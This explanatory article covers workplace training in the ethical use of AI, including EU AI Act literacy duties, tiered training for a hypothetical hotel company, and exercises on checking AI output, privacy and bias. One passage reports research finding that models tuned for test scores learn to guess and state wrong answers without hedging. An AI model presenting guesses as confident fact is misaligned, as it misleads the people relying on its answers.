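# Workplace training in the ethical use of AI: what it teaches, whether it works and who is responsible

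## What workplace AI training is and why employers give it

Workplace AI training is instruction that employers give staff in using artificial intelligence tools competently, lawfully and honestly. It may be a formal workshop, a session with an outside consultant or an informal hour in which colleagues show one another what they have tried. It usually covers generative AI, which is software, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, that produces text, images or other content on request. The usual goal is AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding a person needs to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks and possible harms. The European Union requires organisations that use AI to support their staff's AI literacy, but employers elsewhere also provide training for their own reasons.

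### The tools and how they go wrong

Much of what staff do with AI tools is ordinary office work. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that pay for the workplace version of ChatGPT. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior staff.

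Outside offices, workers often use whatever AI tool is available to them. Among UK businesses that use AI, those in retail, accommodation and food most commonly report free software, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) describes Gene Walinski, who works in the electrical department of a Florida hardware store and consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour. He said that without it he would have to shrug at questions, and "customers don't want to hear that". His employer neither asked him to do this nor tried to stop him.

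The same habit can cause problems at a hotel desk. Suppose a guest emails to cancel a stay two days before arrival, mentions an illness and asks about a refund. The receptionist has a queue, so they paste the email into a free chatbot on a phone and ask for a polite reply. The draft is warm and fluent, but it promises a full refund to anyone who cancels at least 24 hours ahead, which is not the hotel's policy. The receptionist skims it, notices nothing odd and sends it.

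The refund rule is a fabricated output, false content that an AI tool presents as fact. Many people call this a hallucination. The chatbot had no access to the hotel's booking terms, and a 24-hour rule is plausible for a hotel. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages in building a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. In the first stage, the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the paper's mathematics implies that the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. One hotel's refund terms, like a birthday, are hard to work out from patterns.

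In the second stage, developers refine the model. Most of the tests they use to judge it give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune for the score end up with a model that guesses.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how a guess looks to the person reading it. They put 142 factual questions to five models, each once in full and once without a detail needed to answer it, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about "this chief". The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the others. Their error rate on the incomplete questions they answered was 52.0%, against 39.1% for the complete versions. Of all the wrong answers,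 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". These were trivia and exam questions, and the researchers had turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to its minimum, so the error rates would probably be different at a hotel desk. But a guess would still read much like a known fact there, and the guest's email was also an incomplete question because the hotel's terms weren't attached.

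Bias is harder to spot, because a single reply seldom reveals it. The models in that experiment followed job stereotypes when they chose "he" or "she" for a doctor, engineer, nurse or teacher. Stating any identity, whether patient, physician or researcher, lengthened their answers to medical questions by about 45%. Sadi and colleagues also cite research in which models did worse for users who seemed less educated or less proficient in English. A guest who writes in a second language might get a poorer reply than a native speaker with the same problem, and neither the guest nor the receptionist would know.

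The privacy problem begins before the assistant replies, when the receptionist copies a guest's travel dates and illness into an account that the hotel does not control. The hotel cannot find out what happens to those details. An assistant with access to the hotel's mailbox can also put one guest's information into a reply to another.

Checking the booking terms would have caught the false rule. Accepting wrong AI output is over-reliance, which can also do harm more gradually. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights a study of clinicians whose rate of detecting tumours in colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. But if the receptionist refused every draft, the tool would be useless. Training should teach appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting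 it when it is wrong.

Unapproved AI use, or shadow AI, is the use of AI tools for work that the employer has not authorised or does not know about. Some staff deliberately hide it. The assistant on Walinski's phone is a borderline case, since the company has neither authorised it nor objected. Shadow AI makes training difficult because an employer can hardly teach staff to use a tool safely if it does not know they have it.

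### Three aims in one course

Employers tend to teach practical AI skills and responsible use in the same course. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, covers an August 2026 survey of firms in New York and Northern New Jersey. Just over a third of the service firms that use AI had retrained workers because of it, as had more than a fifth of the manufacturers. They taught people to use chatbots, write better prompts (the requests a user types in) and automate routine tasks. Many of the same firms stressed checking the output, understanding bias, following data-security rules and not relying too much on the tool. Onrec's *Workers need to learn how to question AI, not just use it* (2026) reports that the education charity NCFE has launched two workplace qualifications in Britain that combine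 practical use with ethics and critical evaluation.

Courses like these have three aims, which can conflict. One is to get more work done. For the receptionist, that means writing a courteous reply in one minute instead of ten, and the useful lesson is how to word the request.

Employers also want to avoid harm and breaches of the law. The receptionist therefore needs to learn to check every rule, price and date against the hotel's own terms, and to keep guests' personal details out of any chatbot the hotel has not approved.

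Another aim is to act fairly towards customers and colleagues, which takes more than obeying the law. Even if the hotel were advised that it need not honour the refund, the guest would still have made plans around a false promise, and the colleague on the morning shift, who has never seen the email, would have to deal with the guest in person. Training with this aim covers admitting mistakes promptly, treating guests alike and being open with people about AI's part in the work where it matters to them.

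Checking takes time, so the first two aims compete for staff time. A receptionist who has learnt only to prompt well will send more replies an hour and, if nobody checks them, more invented rules. Training that gives heavy warnings but no practice may put people off a tool that could help them. Gray Mytton of NCFE argues that employers should develop technical skill and judgement together. That seems right for teaching, but assessing the two together is a poor way to judge a course, because a rise in speed or AI use is no evidence that staff check what they send.

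Employers probably pay for AI training mainly to get more work done. Most firms in the New York survey wanted to make workers better at their existing jobs. Human Resources Director's *Employers now have an obligation to build AI skills* (2026) cites a report by the consultancy Deloitte that ranks workers' lack of skills as the top obstacle to fitting AI into existing work, above budgets and the technology itself. The standard objection is that trained workers may leave for competitors, and the article quotes an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that workers with AI skills earn up to 56% more than their peers. Christine Vigna, head of personnel at the broadcast technology company Dejero, answers that the greater risk is keeping workers who lack the skills and getting nothing from the company's AI tools. Her argument is stronger for firms that have already bought the tools than for those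 still deciding whether to.

### How common AI use and training are

Two ONS surveys give different figures for AI use. The first asked UK businesses in the second half of June 2026 which of a list of AI technologies they used, and 38,637 replied, a response rate of 26.7%. Of those with ten or more employees, 35% used at least one, up from around 12% in September 2023. Only 11% said that more than half of their workforce had received AI-related training. The second survey covered individuals in Great Britain between 6 May and 28 June 2026, and 55% of employed and self-employed people said they used AI for work or education.

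Part of the gap between 35% and 55% is probably unapproved use, and the ONS suggests that employees may be using tools independently of their firms. But the surveys also cover different things. The figure for individuals includes study and self-employment, and the business survey leaves out finance and most of the public sector. AI use is also lower in hospitality than in business overall. According to Retail Week, about 21% of retail businesses in the ONS data used AI, and hospitality was only slightly higher. The receptionist's hotel is therefore more likely than most businesses to have no official AI tool, though its staff may use AI on their own phones.

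Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Only 26% said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Gallup surveys a random sample of adults who work for organisations, so its figures exclude the self-employed.

Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026) is the best US source on access to training. The New York Fed surveyed a nationally representative sample in November 2025. Among employed respondents, 39% had used AI tools in their job in the previous twelve months. About 38% considered AI training important to them, but only 15.9% had an employer that offered any. Another 37% said their workplace did not provide AI tools, and 11% said their employer prohibited them. Among workers earning under $50,000 a year, 15.9% had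 used AI tools at work, compared with 66.3% of those earning over $200,000.

The economists also asked workers without access to training how much of their salary they would give up for the same job with extensive AI training. The average was 11.4%, but about 61% would give up nothing, so the median was zero. Workers without a college degree would give up more than graduates would, though they are among the least likely to have an employer that offers training.

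Many employers leave staff to teach themselves about AI. Bright Horizons' *Skills Crisis Intensifies as AI Reshapes Workplace* (2025) reports a Harris Poll online survey of 2,017 employed US adults, conducted between 31 July and 14 August 2025. In the survey, 42% thought their employer expected them to learn AI on their own, and 50% reported no AI training from their employer. The company's press release also reports that 76% of workers use AI where employers provide training, compared with 25% where they do not. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, because employers who train staff are also the ones who supply the tools. Bright Horizons sells education benefits to employers, so it gains if training appears scarce, but the New York Fed, which sells no courses, found that training was even scarcer.

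Access to training may even be shrinking. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026) describes PwC's 2026 survey of 49,364 workers in 48 countries and regions. AI use at work rose ten percentage points in a year to 64%, while the share of workers with access to the learning resources they needed, for AI or anything else, fell from 59% to 51%. TechIntelPro's *JFF 2026 Survey Worker Pessimism Rises as AI Training Gaps Widen* gives a figure specific to AI training. The non-profit Jobs for the Future found that 36% of workers felt they had the training to use AI, down from 45% a year earlier.

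An employer who wants to do better has to decide what to teach, find out whether the training changes what people do, and decide who is responsible for any errors that remain. At the hotel, that means asking what the receptionist would have needed to know, whether a course would have helped while guests were queuing at the desk, and whether the receptionist, the hotel or the company behind the chatbot now owes the guest an answer.

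## What the law requires and which staff need which training

The European Union's AI Act has two rules on staff training. Article 4 places a general duty on organisations of any size or trade that use AI in their work. Article 26 adds a stricter rule for people who oversee high-risk systems, which carry heavier duties because they are used in areas such as hiring. Legislators softened the general duty in July 2026, and the stricter rule will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

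### The general duty, old and new

Article 4 took effect on 2 February 2025. It applied to providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them. The receptionist's hotel is a deployer, and the company behind the chatbot is a provider. Both had to act "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" in their staff and anyone else who worked with AI on their behalf, such as agency receptionists. They had to consider what those people already knew, the setting in which they would use the system, and the guests or others on whom they would use it.

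The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people, with the same factors in mind, but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the deleted words beside the new ones.

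The change is smaller than it looks, because the words "to their best extent" already made the old duty one of effort. The European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers, in the 2025 version written for that duty, stated that employers had no obligation to measure what staff knew. The new wording removes the target of a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the old wording, an inspector could in principle have argued that a receptionist who had never heard of fabricated output fell short of that level, whatever course the hotel had run. Now the inspector can only assess whether what the hotel did suited the staff, the system and the guests.

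The reasons for the amendment are in recital 8, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Businesses had told legislators that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The recital also says that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and sanctions. That is an odd reason to weaken an obligation, since employers who already treat literacy as a priority were not the ones who needed the rule. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform KI-Campus, still welcomed the result as a pragmatic adjustment because the duty survived.

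The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, and requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states are represented, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Employers can therefore expect more concrete guidance than Article 4 provides.

### What employers still have to do

In *AI literacy*, its guidance on the new wording, Germany's federal network agency (the Bundesnetzagentur) says an organisation should give its staff a general understanding of AI, know whether it is a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of each system in the setting where staff use it, and keep up with new developments. The organisation does not need standardised training, an outside certificate or an AI officer. It may choose anything from self-study to a long course, but its choices should make sense to an outsider.

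According to the Commission's answers, a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text falls under Article 4 and should tell them about risks such as hallucination. Just asking staff to read the tool's instructions may well not be enough. People with a degree in AI development will normally count as AI-literate, but the employer should still ask whether they understand the legal and ethical side of the systems it uses. These answers interpret Article 4 as it stood before the amendment, but the amendment did not change whom the duty covers.

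An employer's AI literacy duty still applies when a person checks everything the AI produces. The law blog Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) explains that literacy matters more for the people who do the checking, because they cannot oversee a system they do not understand. This includes a receptionist who reads an AI draft before sending it.

It is less clear whether the duty covers unapproved use. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text, which defines a deployer as an organisation using an AI system "under its authority" and exempts only personal, non-professional use. Replying to guests is professional use even on a private phone. But a hotel that does not know about the chatbot could argue that nobody is using it under the hotel's authority. That argument would be hard to make if a manager knew about the habit and let it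 continue. It is safer to assume that the duty applies, since telling staff which tools they may use takes little effort.

The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU when people use the output of their AI systems inside it, so a London hotel that sends AI-drafted emails to guests in Lyon may have the same duty. Employers in the EU should check national law and any collective agreement, because the Act allows both to give workers stronger protection.

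The Commission considers it enough to keep an internal record of training and other guidance. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends noting the type of measure, its content and length, and who took part. A useful entry for the hotel might read: "Forty minutes on the drafting tool; 22 reception staff; invented rules and guests' personal data; chosen because they write to guests directly." The reason for the choice matters most under the new wording, because it shows that the hotel considered the staff and the setting. The agency warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

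### Who supervises the duty

Each member state's market surveillance authorities, which check that products and AI systems follow EU rules, supervise Article 4. They could start doing so on 2 August 2026, six days after the new wording took effect, so no public authority could enforce the stricter version during the almost eighteen months it applied.

The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office new powers, mainly over companies that build both an AI model and the system that runs on it. Those powers cover only providers, and deployers that are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. If a hotel buys a chatbot from such a company, its national authority still supervises it.

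It was unclear from the start whether employers could be fined for breaching Article 4. Cabral (2025) pointed out on the blog EU Law Analysis that the Act's list of fines omits the article. The Commission answered that member states could set penalties in national law. The amended Act requires them to make rules for any infringement, with options including administrative fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so the consequences depend on the country. However, the AI Office may fine the providers it supervises for infringing any applicable provision, including those missing from the list.

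Authorities may seldom pursue poor training by itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* reports that a commissioner from the Irish regulator expected an organisation's record on AI literacy to count for or against it in a wider case. The European Commission thought a sanction more likely if there was proof that an incident happened because staff lacked training or guidance. Both statements predate the softer wording, which gives authorities even less reason to open a case about training alone.

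### The stricter rule for high-risk systems

Software that ranks job applicants is probably the high-risk system an ordinary employer is most likely to own. Article 26(2), set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight of such systems to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A course can supply only part of this. A recruiter who understands the software's weaknesses still lacks authority if they need the director's permission to depart from its ranking, and lacks support if they must get through 400 applications by Friday.

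The rest of Article 26 indicates what overseers have to learn. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. The employer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. Before using a high-risk system on its own workers, it must tell them and their representatives.

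These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hotel company that bought its CV-screening software in 2026 might therefore stay outside Article 26 for years. It would have to ask the vendor whether an update counted as a significant change.

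Some recruitment software is not high-risk. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 6 exempts a system listed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs to the same layout would probably qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. A tool that scores applicants for suitability almost certainly does this. A provider that considers its listed system exempt must document its assessment, so an employer can ask to see it.

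Employers also need their own written reasoning. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* observes that most teams have opinions about whether a system is high-risk, but few have an approved note explaining why. It also finds that teams asked to show human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the recruiter can recognise a bad ranking or is allowed to reject it.

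Recruiters should not wait until December 2027 for training. Article 4 already requires employers to consider the people on whom they use AI, and an applicant can lose a job to a faulty ranking without learning why.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and voluntary standards

According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European technology think tank Interface, no other jurisdiction had a binding, economy-wide AI literacy duty as of August 2026. A US executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but employers need not take part.

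American companies can use the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as a guide. The framework is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it. It never uses the term "AI literacy", but it recommends that staff receive risk training relevant to their duties. An American hotel that followed it would teach receptionists to check drafts and protect guests' data, much as a German hotel would.

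The United Kingdom offers AI training to workers but puts no general duty on employers to provide it. With partners including Google, Microsoft and IBM, the government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, a target it raised in January 2026 from 7.5 million. Skills England, a government body, has published a benchmark for workplace AI skills that covers technical, non-technical and responsible use. The free AI Skills Hub offers short industry courses assessed against that benchmark. People who complete them earn a digital badge, which they can take to a new job, unlike a record in an employer's files. However, they may have to train in their own time, with no contribution from their employer.

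ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. Its competence clause, like those in other ISO management standards, requires the organisation to decide what competence people need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. Adopting the standard is voluntary, and outside auditors can certify organisations that do. Certification doesn't test staff, so a certified hotel could still employ a receptionist who would miss a refund rule invented by AI. For an EU employer, the standard is mainly useful as a model for keeping records.

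### Sorting staff into three tiers

Neither Article 4 nor any of these alternatives specifies who should attend which session. Interface proposes three tiers of training, based on what people do with AI and what could go wrong rather than on their seniority or technical background. The baseline tier is for everyone, including contractors, and covers what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, the general risks, and whom to tell about a problem. The operational tier is for workers who have to use AI in their role, and covers the limits of their system, how to check its output and when to pass a problem on. The oversight tier is for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. They learn to spot malfunctions, bias and drift (a gradual decline in accuracy as conditions change), to override the system, and to tell high-risk uses from prohibited ones, such as software that infers workers'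 emotions from their faces.

The tiers are cumulative, so a person in the oversight tier also needs the training for the other two. Someone who uses a chatbot occasionally is in the baseline tier and moves to the operational tier if the chatbot becomes integral to the job.

In the PDF edition of their brief, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) turn this into a procedure. An employer lists its AI systems and the people who interact with each, assigns every person to a tier, trains them to that level, records what it did and why, and reviews the result. An invented hotel company in the EU with 300 staff illustrates the procedure.

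The company's first list contains three systems, which translate notices into the languages that housekeeping and kitchen staff read, draft replies to guests, and score CVs. The list is probably incomplete, because software invoices don't show which chatbots people use on their phones. The company should ask staff what else they use and promise not to punish honest answers, since otherwise it will hear only about the tools it already knows.

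The company lists the names of the people who deal with each system. For the CV software, it should also record who may overrule a score. For the translated notices, it should record who is responsible for their accuracy, which here would be the managers who issue them. The company then assigns each person a training tier.

| Staff | Number | AI system | Baseline | Operational | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
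| Housekeeping and kitchen | 180 | Machine-translated notices, which they only read | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Reception and booking | 90 | Drafting tool | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Managers | 25 | The same drafting tool | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Recruiters | 5 | CV-screening system | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **300** | | **300** | **120** | **5** |

The law may not require anything for the 180 housekeeping and kitchen staff. The Commission describes the duty as covering anyone who deals directly with an AI system, and a cleaner who reads a translated notice may not count as doing so. The baseline session is still worth giving, because the cleaner is the last person who can notice if a translation gets the dilution of a cleaning product wrong. Cleaners will be more likely to ask if they know that AI translated the notice and that it makes mistakes.

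The 25 managers need the same operational training as the receptionists because they use the same tool and can send the same kind of false promise. The five recruiters also count towards the 120, but a session on guest emails would be little use to them, and their operational training has to cover the CV software. The company therefore needs one operational course for 115 people and another for five.

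The tiers also affect the cost. Suppose the baseline session takes 45 minutes, an operational course three hours and the oversight course seven. The company would spend 620 hours of staff time in total, with 225 on the baseline, 360 on the operational tier and 35 on oversight. Sending all 300 people on the operational course would raise the total to 1,160 hours, and the extra 540 would go to teaching housekeeping and kitchen staff to check drafts they never write. The company would do better to spend that money on training the people who handle CVs and guest emails.

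The records differ by tier. For the baseline, Interface considers an attendance record, or something similar, to be sufficient. For the operational tier, the company needs a record for each system and a written reason that connects the training to the role and its risks. For the recruiters, it should document an assessment of their competence and the decision to put them in charge of oversight. Article 4 does not require an assessment, but it is hard to see how the company could otherwise show that the recruiters have the competence Article 26(2) will require.

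The company should review the oversight tier at least once a year, and any tier when a system or role changes. For example, the Act lists allocating shifts according to individual workers' behaviour as a high-risk use. If the company bought rota software that did this, the managers overseeing it would move to the oversight tier, even though their job titles had not changed.

One weakness of the framework is that its operational tier covers only workers who are required to use AI. The hardware store assistant who consults AI on his phone once an hour is not required to, so an employer who applied the definition literally would give him only baseline training, even though he relies on AI all day. It makes more sense to base training on how often people use a tool and what they use it for.

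The other problem is that the oversight tier follows the Act's definition of high risk, which does not always match the harm a mistake can do. A mistranslated allergen notice in the hotel kitchen could put a guest in hospital, but a translation tool is not ordinarily a high-risk system. The company should have someone who reads both languages check translated safety notices, whatever the tool's tier.

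### Flexible or too vague to enforce

Employers differ too much for one standard. Interface cites Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of large enterprises. National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Article 4 covers both a guesthouse that uses a chatbot to translate its menu and a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. A standard strict enough for the bank would be excessive for the guesthouse, which can probably meet its duty with a free online course and an hour's discussion of its own tools. Roles also vary within a firm, as they do at the hotel company. A detailed syllabus in the law would also soon be out of date.

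The objection to the duty is that nobody can tell an adequate effort from a token one. Velasco and colleagues argue that the market rewards courses that appear to satisfy the law, whether or not participants learn from them, because the Commission requires no certificate and accepts no course as proof. They add that training aimed at productivity may not teach staff how AI fails, which is the law's concern. They also find no published evidence that any programme achieves what Article 4 requires. Even so, they advise against certification for now, because a certificate without a sound test behind it would give official approval to token training.

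Cabral questions whether Article 4 can apply at all. The Act defines AI literacy as skills that allow "providers, deployers and affected persons" to deploy AI in an informed way. When a hotel uses AI, the deployer is the hotel, not its receptionist. Cabral concludes that the definition does not work for staff, and that Article 4 cannot apply because it depends on that definition. National authorities are unlikely to accept this, and the Bundesnetzagentur already treats the duty as binding. But legislators left the definition unchanged when they rewrote Article 4 in 2026, so an employer's lawyer could still try the argument.

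The objection about vagueness is the stronger of the two, though it applies less to the new wording than to the old, because an authority no longer has to decide what a "sufficient" level is. An employer that has done nothing is plainly in breach. One that shows the same generic video to all 300 staff, including recruiters, also risks being found in breach, because it has ignored the factors that Article 4 requires it to consider. An authority would struggle to prove a breach where the training falls between that video and a good course, and a careful employer gains little legal advantage from doing better.

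Article 26 gives inspectors a stronger basis for enforcement. They will be able to ask the hotel company to name its overseers, show what each has learned, and explain what happens when a recruiter disagrees with a score. If the new rules cover the company's CV-screening system, the company will need to have these answers for five people by December 2027.

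## What the training teaches

Almost anyone who uses AI at work needs to know how to choose suitable tasks, check output, protect data, notice unfair treatment, tell colleagues what the AI did, and refuse unethical uses. For each subject, staff need a rule they can remember, the reason for it, and practice on their own work. Published courses cover these subjects unevenly.

### Choosing the task

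Staff should give AI a task only if they can tell a good result from a bad one, and if checking the result is quicker than doing the work themselves. People who cannot judge an answer have no protection against a fabricated one. A receptionist can judge a thank-you note at a glance, but needs the booking terms to check a reply about refunds.

A task that suits AI poorly can become suitable when someone supplies the facts the AI lacks. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District. In one office, many staff had trained in health but had to write legal documents. They gave a custom version of a chatbot the relevant rules to draw on. For each type of document, the course also specified which part AI could prepare, which part the official had to write, and where a person had to review the result. The hotel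 could treat cancellation emails the same way, with AI drafting the greeting and apology and the receptionist writing the sentence about money.

*The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (US Department of Labor, 2026) suggests an exercise in which workers try AI on a routine task and compare the result with their usual approach. Receptionists, for example, could write two of yesterday's emails both by hand and with AI, and time each version, including any checking. An email giving directions from the airport might take ten minutes by hand and three with AI. A two-line booking confirmation might take one minute by hand and two with AI, so it would be quicker to write without AI.

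Some tasks fail the test however much time AI would save. For example, a receptionist cannot look up the right answer to whether to waive the fee for a guest who is ill. Someone at the hotel has to decide and be ready to explain the decision to the guest.

### Checking the output

Training teaches workers to check every fact that someone will act on against a source outside the chatbot. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count, because its second answer can be as wrong as its first. The Department of Labor also wants workers to look for gaps and missing steps, which are harder to find than false statements because everything on the page may be true.

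A trainer can give each receptionist the hotel's booking terms and ten drafts, three of which contain planted errors. One has an invented refund rule, another has the right rule with the wrong date, and the third is accurate but leaves out that the deposit is non-refundable. The score should count good drafts rejected as well as errors missed, because otherwise a receptionist could get full marks by rejecting all ten, without having learnt when to rely on a draft.

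Staff then need to know how much to check, which they can partly work out with arithmetic. Suppose an employee sends 60 AI drafts a day and 3% contain a serious error, an average of 1.8 a day. Checking every draft for two minutes takes two hours, more than a quarter of a working day. If 15 of the drafts deal with refunds, safety or contracts and contain two-thirds of the errors, checking only those 15 takes half an hour. These figures are invented, but an employer can replace them with its own.

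| | Check nothing | Check the 15 | Check all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time per day | 0 | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Serious errors caught per day | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Serious errors sent per day | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Checking time per error caught | – | 25 minutes | 67 minutes |

Checking only the 15 drafts saves 90 minutes a day and lets through 0.6 errors, or three in a five-day week. Checking the other 45 would take 150 minutes per error found, which comes to €50 if an hour of the employee's time costs €20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do. A wrong breakfast time probably does less than €50 of harm. Wrong directions that make a guest miss a flight do much more, and they would be among the 45 unchecked drafts because nobody thinks of directions as a safety matter.

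The table assumes that employees notice every error in the drafts they check, so it overstates how many errors both full and selective checking catch. People who read 60 drafts in a row may become careless. If they caught only half the errors in 60 drafts but four-fifths of those in the 15 selected, full checking would catch 0.9 errors a day, while selective checking would catch 0.96 in a quarter of the time.

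Selective checking requires the employee to glance at all 60 drafts to pick out the 15, which adds ten minutes at ten seconds each. A quick glance can also miss a line about refunds at the end of a reply about parking. The two-thirds figure needs testing as well. The employee can test it by also checking five of the other 45 drafts each day, chosen at random, which takes another ten minutes a day and covers 100 drafts in 20 working days. On the figures above, those 100 should contain one or two serious errors. If they contain five, the employee is almost certainly checking the wrong drafts.

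Working through this calculation with real figures is a good second exercise. Each person sorts a day's drafts by whether they would check them, then compares results with a colleague. The hotel needs a rule for the drafts they disagree about.

### Personal data and unfair treatment

Staff using a chatbot the employer has not approved should enter only what they would be content for a stranger to read, while those using an approved one should enter only what the task needs. The hotel loses control of whatever staff enter, and FutureDotNow's *The AI-embedded Essential Digital Skills Framework*, a list of digital tasks for British workers, warns that others may use what people share online to train AI systems. Confidential business information, such as the rates a hotel has agreed with a tour operator, needs the same care.

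In the exercise, staff rewrite a real request to remove personal details. "Mrs Keller in room 214 has pneumonia and can't come on 9 May" becomes "a guest wants to cancel two days before arrival", with the booking terms attached. The chatbot drafts just as good a reply, and the receptionist adds the sympathy by hand. The trainer should then hand out a harder example with no names in it, such as a complaint about "the bride at Saturday's wedding". If the hotel had only one wedding that Saturday, anyone who knows the hotel can identify her. This example helps correct the common belief that deleting the name is enough.

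Unfair treatment of groups rarely shows in a single reply, so the training teaches people to compare how an AI tool treats similar cases. For example, a trainer can write the same complaint twice, once in fluent English and once in the English of someone still learning it, and have the class enter both into the tool a hotel uses to draft replies. The class should then count something concrete, such as how many replies to each version offer another date.

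One pair of replies proves nothing, since the same request can produce different answers each time. Suppose the class runs each version ten times, and eight of the replies to the fluent guest offer another date, compared with four of the replies to the other guest. Even if the tool treated both alike, a gap at least that wide would turn up by chance about one time in six. The result is a reason to tell whoever manages the tool, who can run the test a few hundred times, but a good trainer will explain that it doesn't prove bias. Recruiters need a stricter version of this exercise with CVs.

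### Telling colleagues and refusing a use

Staff should tell a colleague how AI was used in a piece of work whenever knowing this would change how carefully the colleague reads it. People who receive a summary from a colleague normally assume that the colleague has read the original. If AI wrote the summary, perhaps nobody has. The writer expects the reader to catch mistakes, but the reader trusts the writer, so neither catches them. Acknowledging AI's part also matters where people judge the author by the work, as with a report that counts towards a promotion. What to tell customers is a separate question with its own legal rules.

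In a short exercise, staff write a one-line handover note that states what AI did and what the sender checked, for example "AI drafted this; I checked the dates against the booking system but not the prices." The part about checking is more useful, because the morning shift can see from it what still needs checking. The class then decides which of several items need such a note. Corrected spelling does not, but minutes that AI wrote from a recording do, unless someone who was there has read them through. Managers should attend this part, because staff will stop writing the notes if managers treat them as an admission of laziness.

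Staff also need to know to refuse, or at least pause and ask, when someone wants them to deceive people with AI, put protected data into it, or rely on its answer where a mistake could hurt someone and nobody can check. The Department of Labor recommends practising ambiguous situations in which people have to weigh organisational, legal and personal values. At the hotel, a manager might ask a receptionist to have the chatbot write ten enthusiastic guest reviews, or to go through colleagues' sick notes and list who is "unreliable". Each participant practises answering the manager out loud, because people who know a request is wrong may still struggle to say so on the spot.

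It is harder to know whom to tell when a manager is the one asking for an unethical use of AI. Every course should name a contact outside the line of command, and participants should write to that person during the session. If nobody replies by the end of the week, the employer has found a problem with its escalation procedure that a quiz would not have revealed.

### Who writes the courses, and what they leave out

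Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) sets out six skills: writing clear instructions, using AI for routine tasks, using simple automation software, adjusting a tool's settings, understanding the risks, and analysing information with AI. The agency classes the last two as responsible or ethical. Analysing information includes checking for accuracy, but also recognising trends, which is an ordinary tool skill. Ethics therefore accounts for one or two of the six skills, depending on whether analysis is counted. The benchmark mentions privacy only as a setting that users can adjust, and does not mention bias, disclosure or reporting a problem. Course writers could cover all of these topics under "risks" or leave them out.

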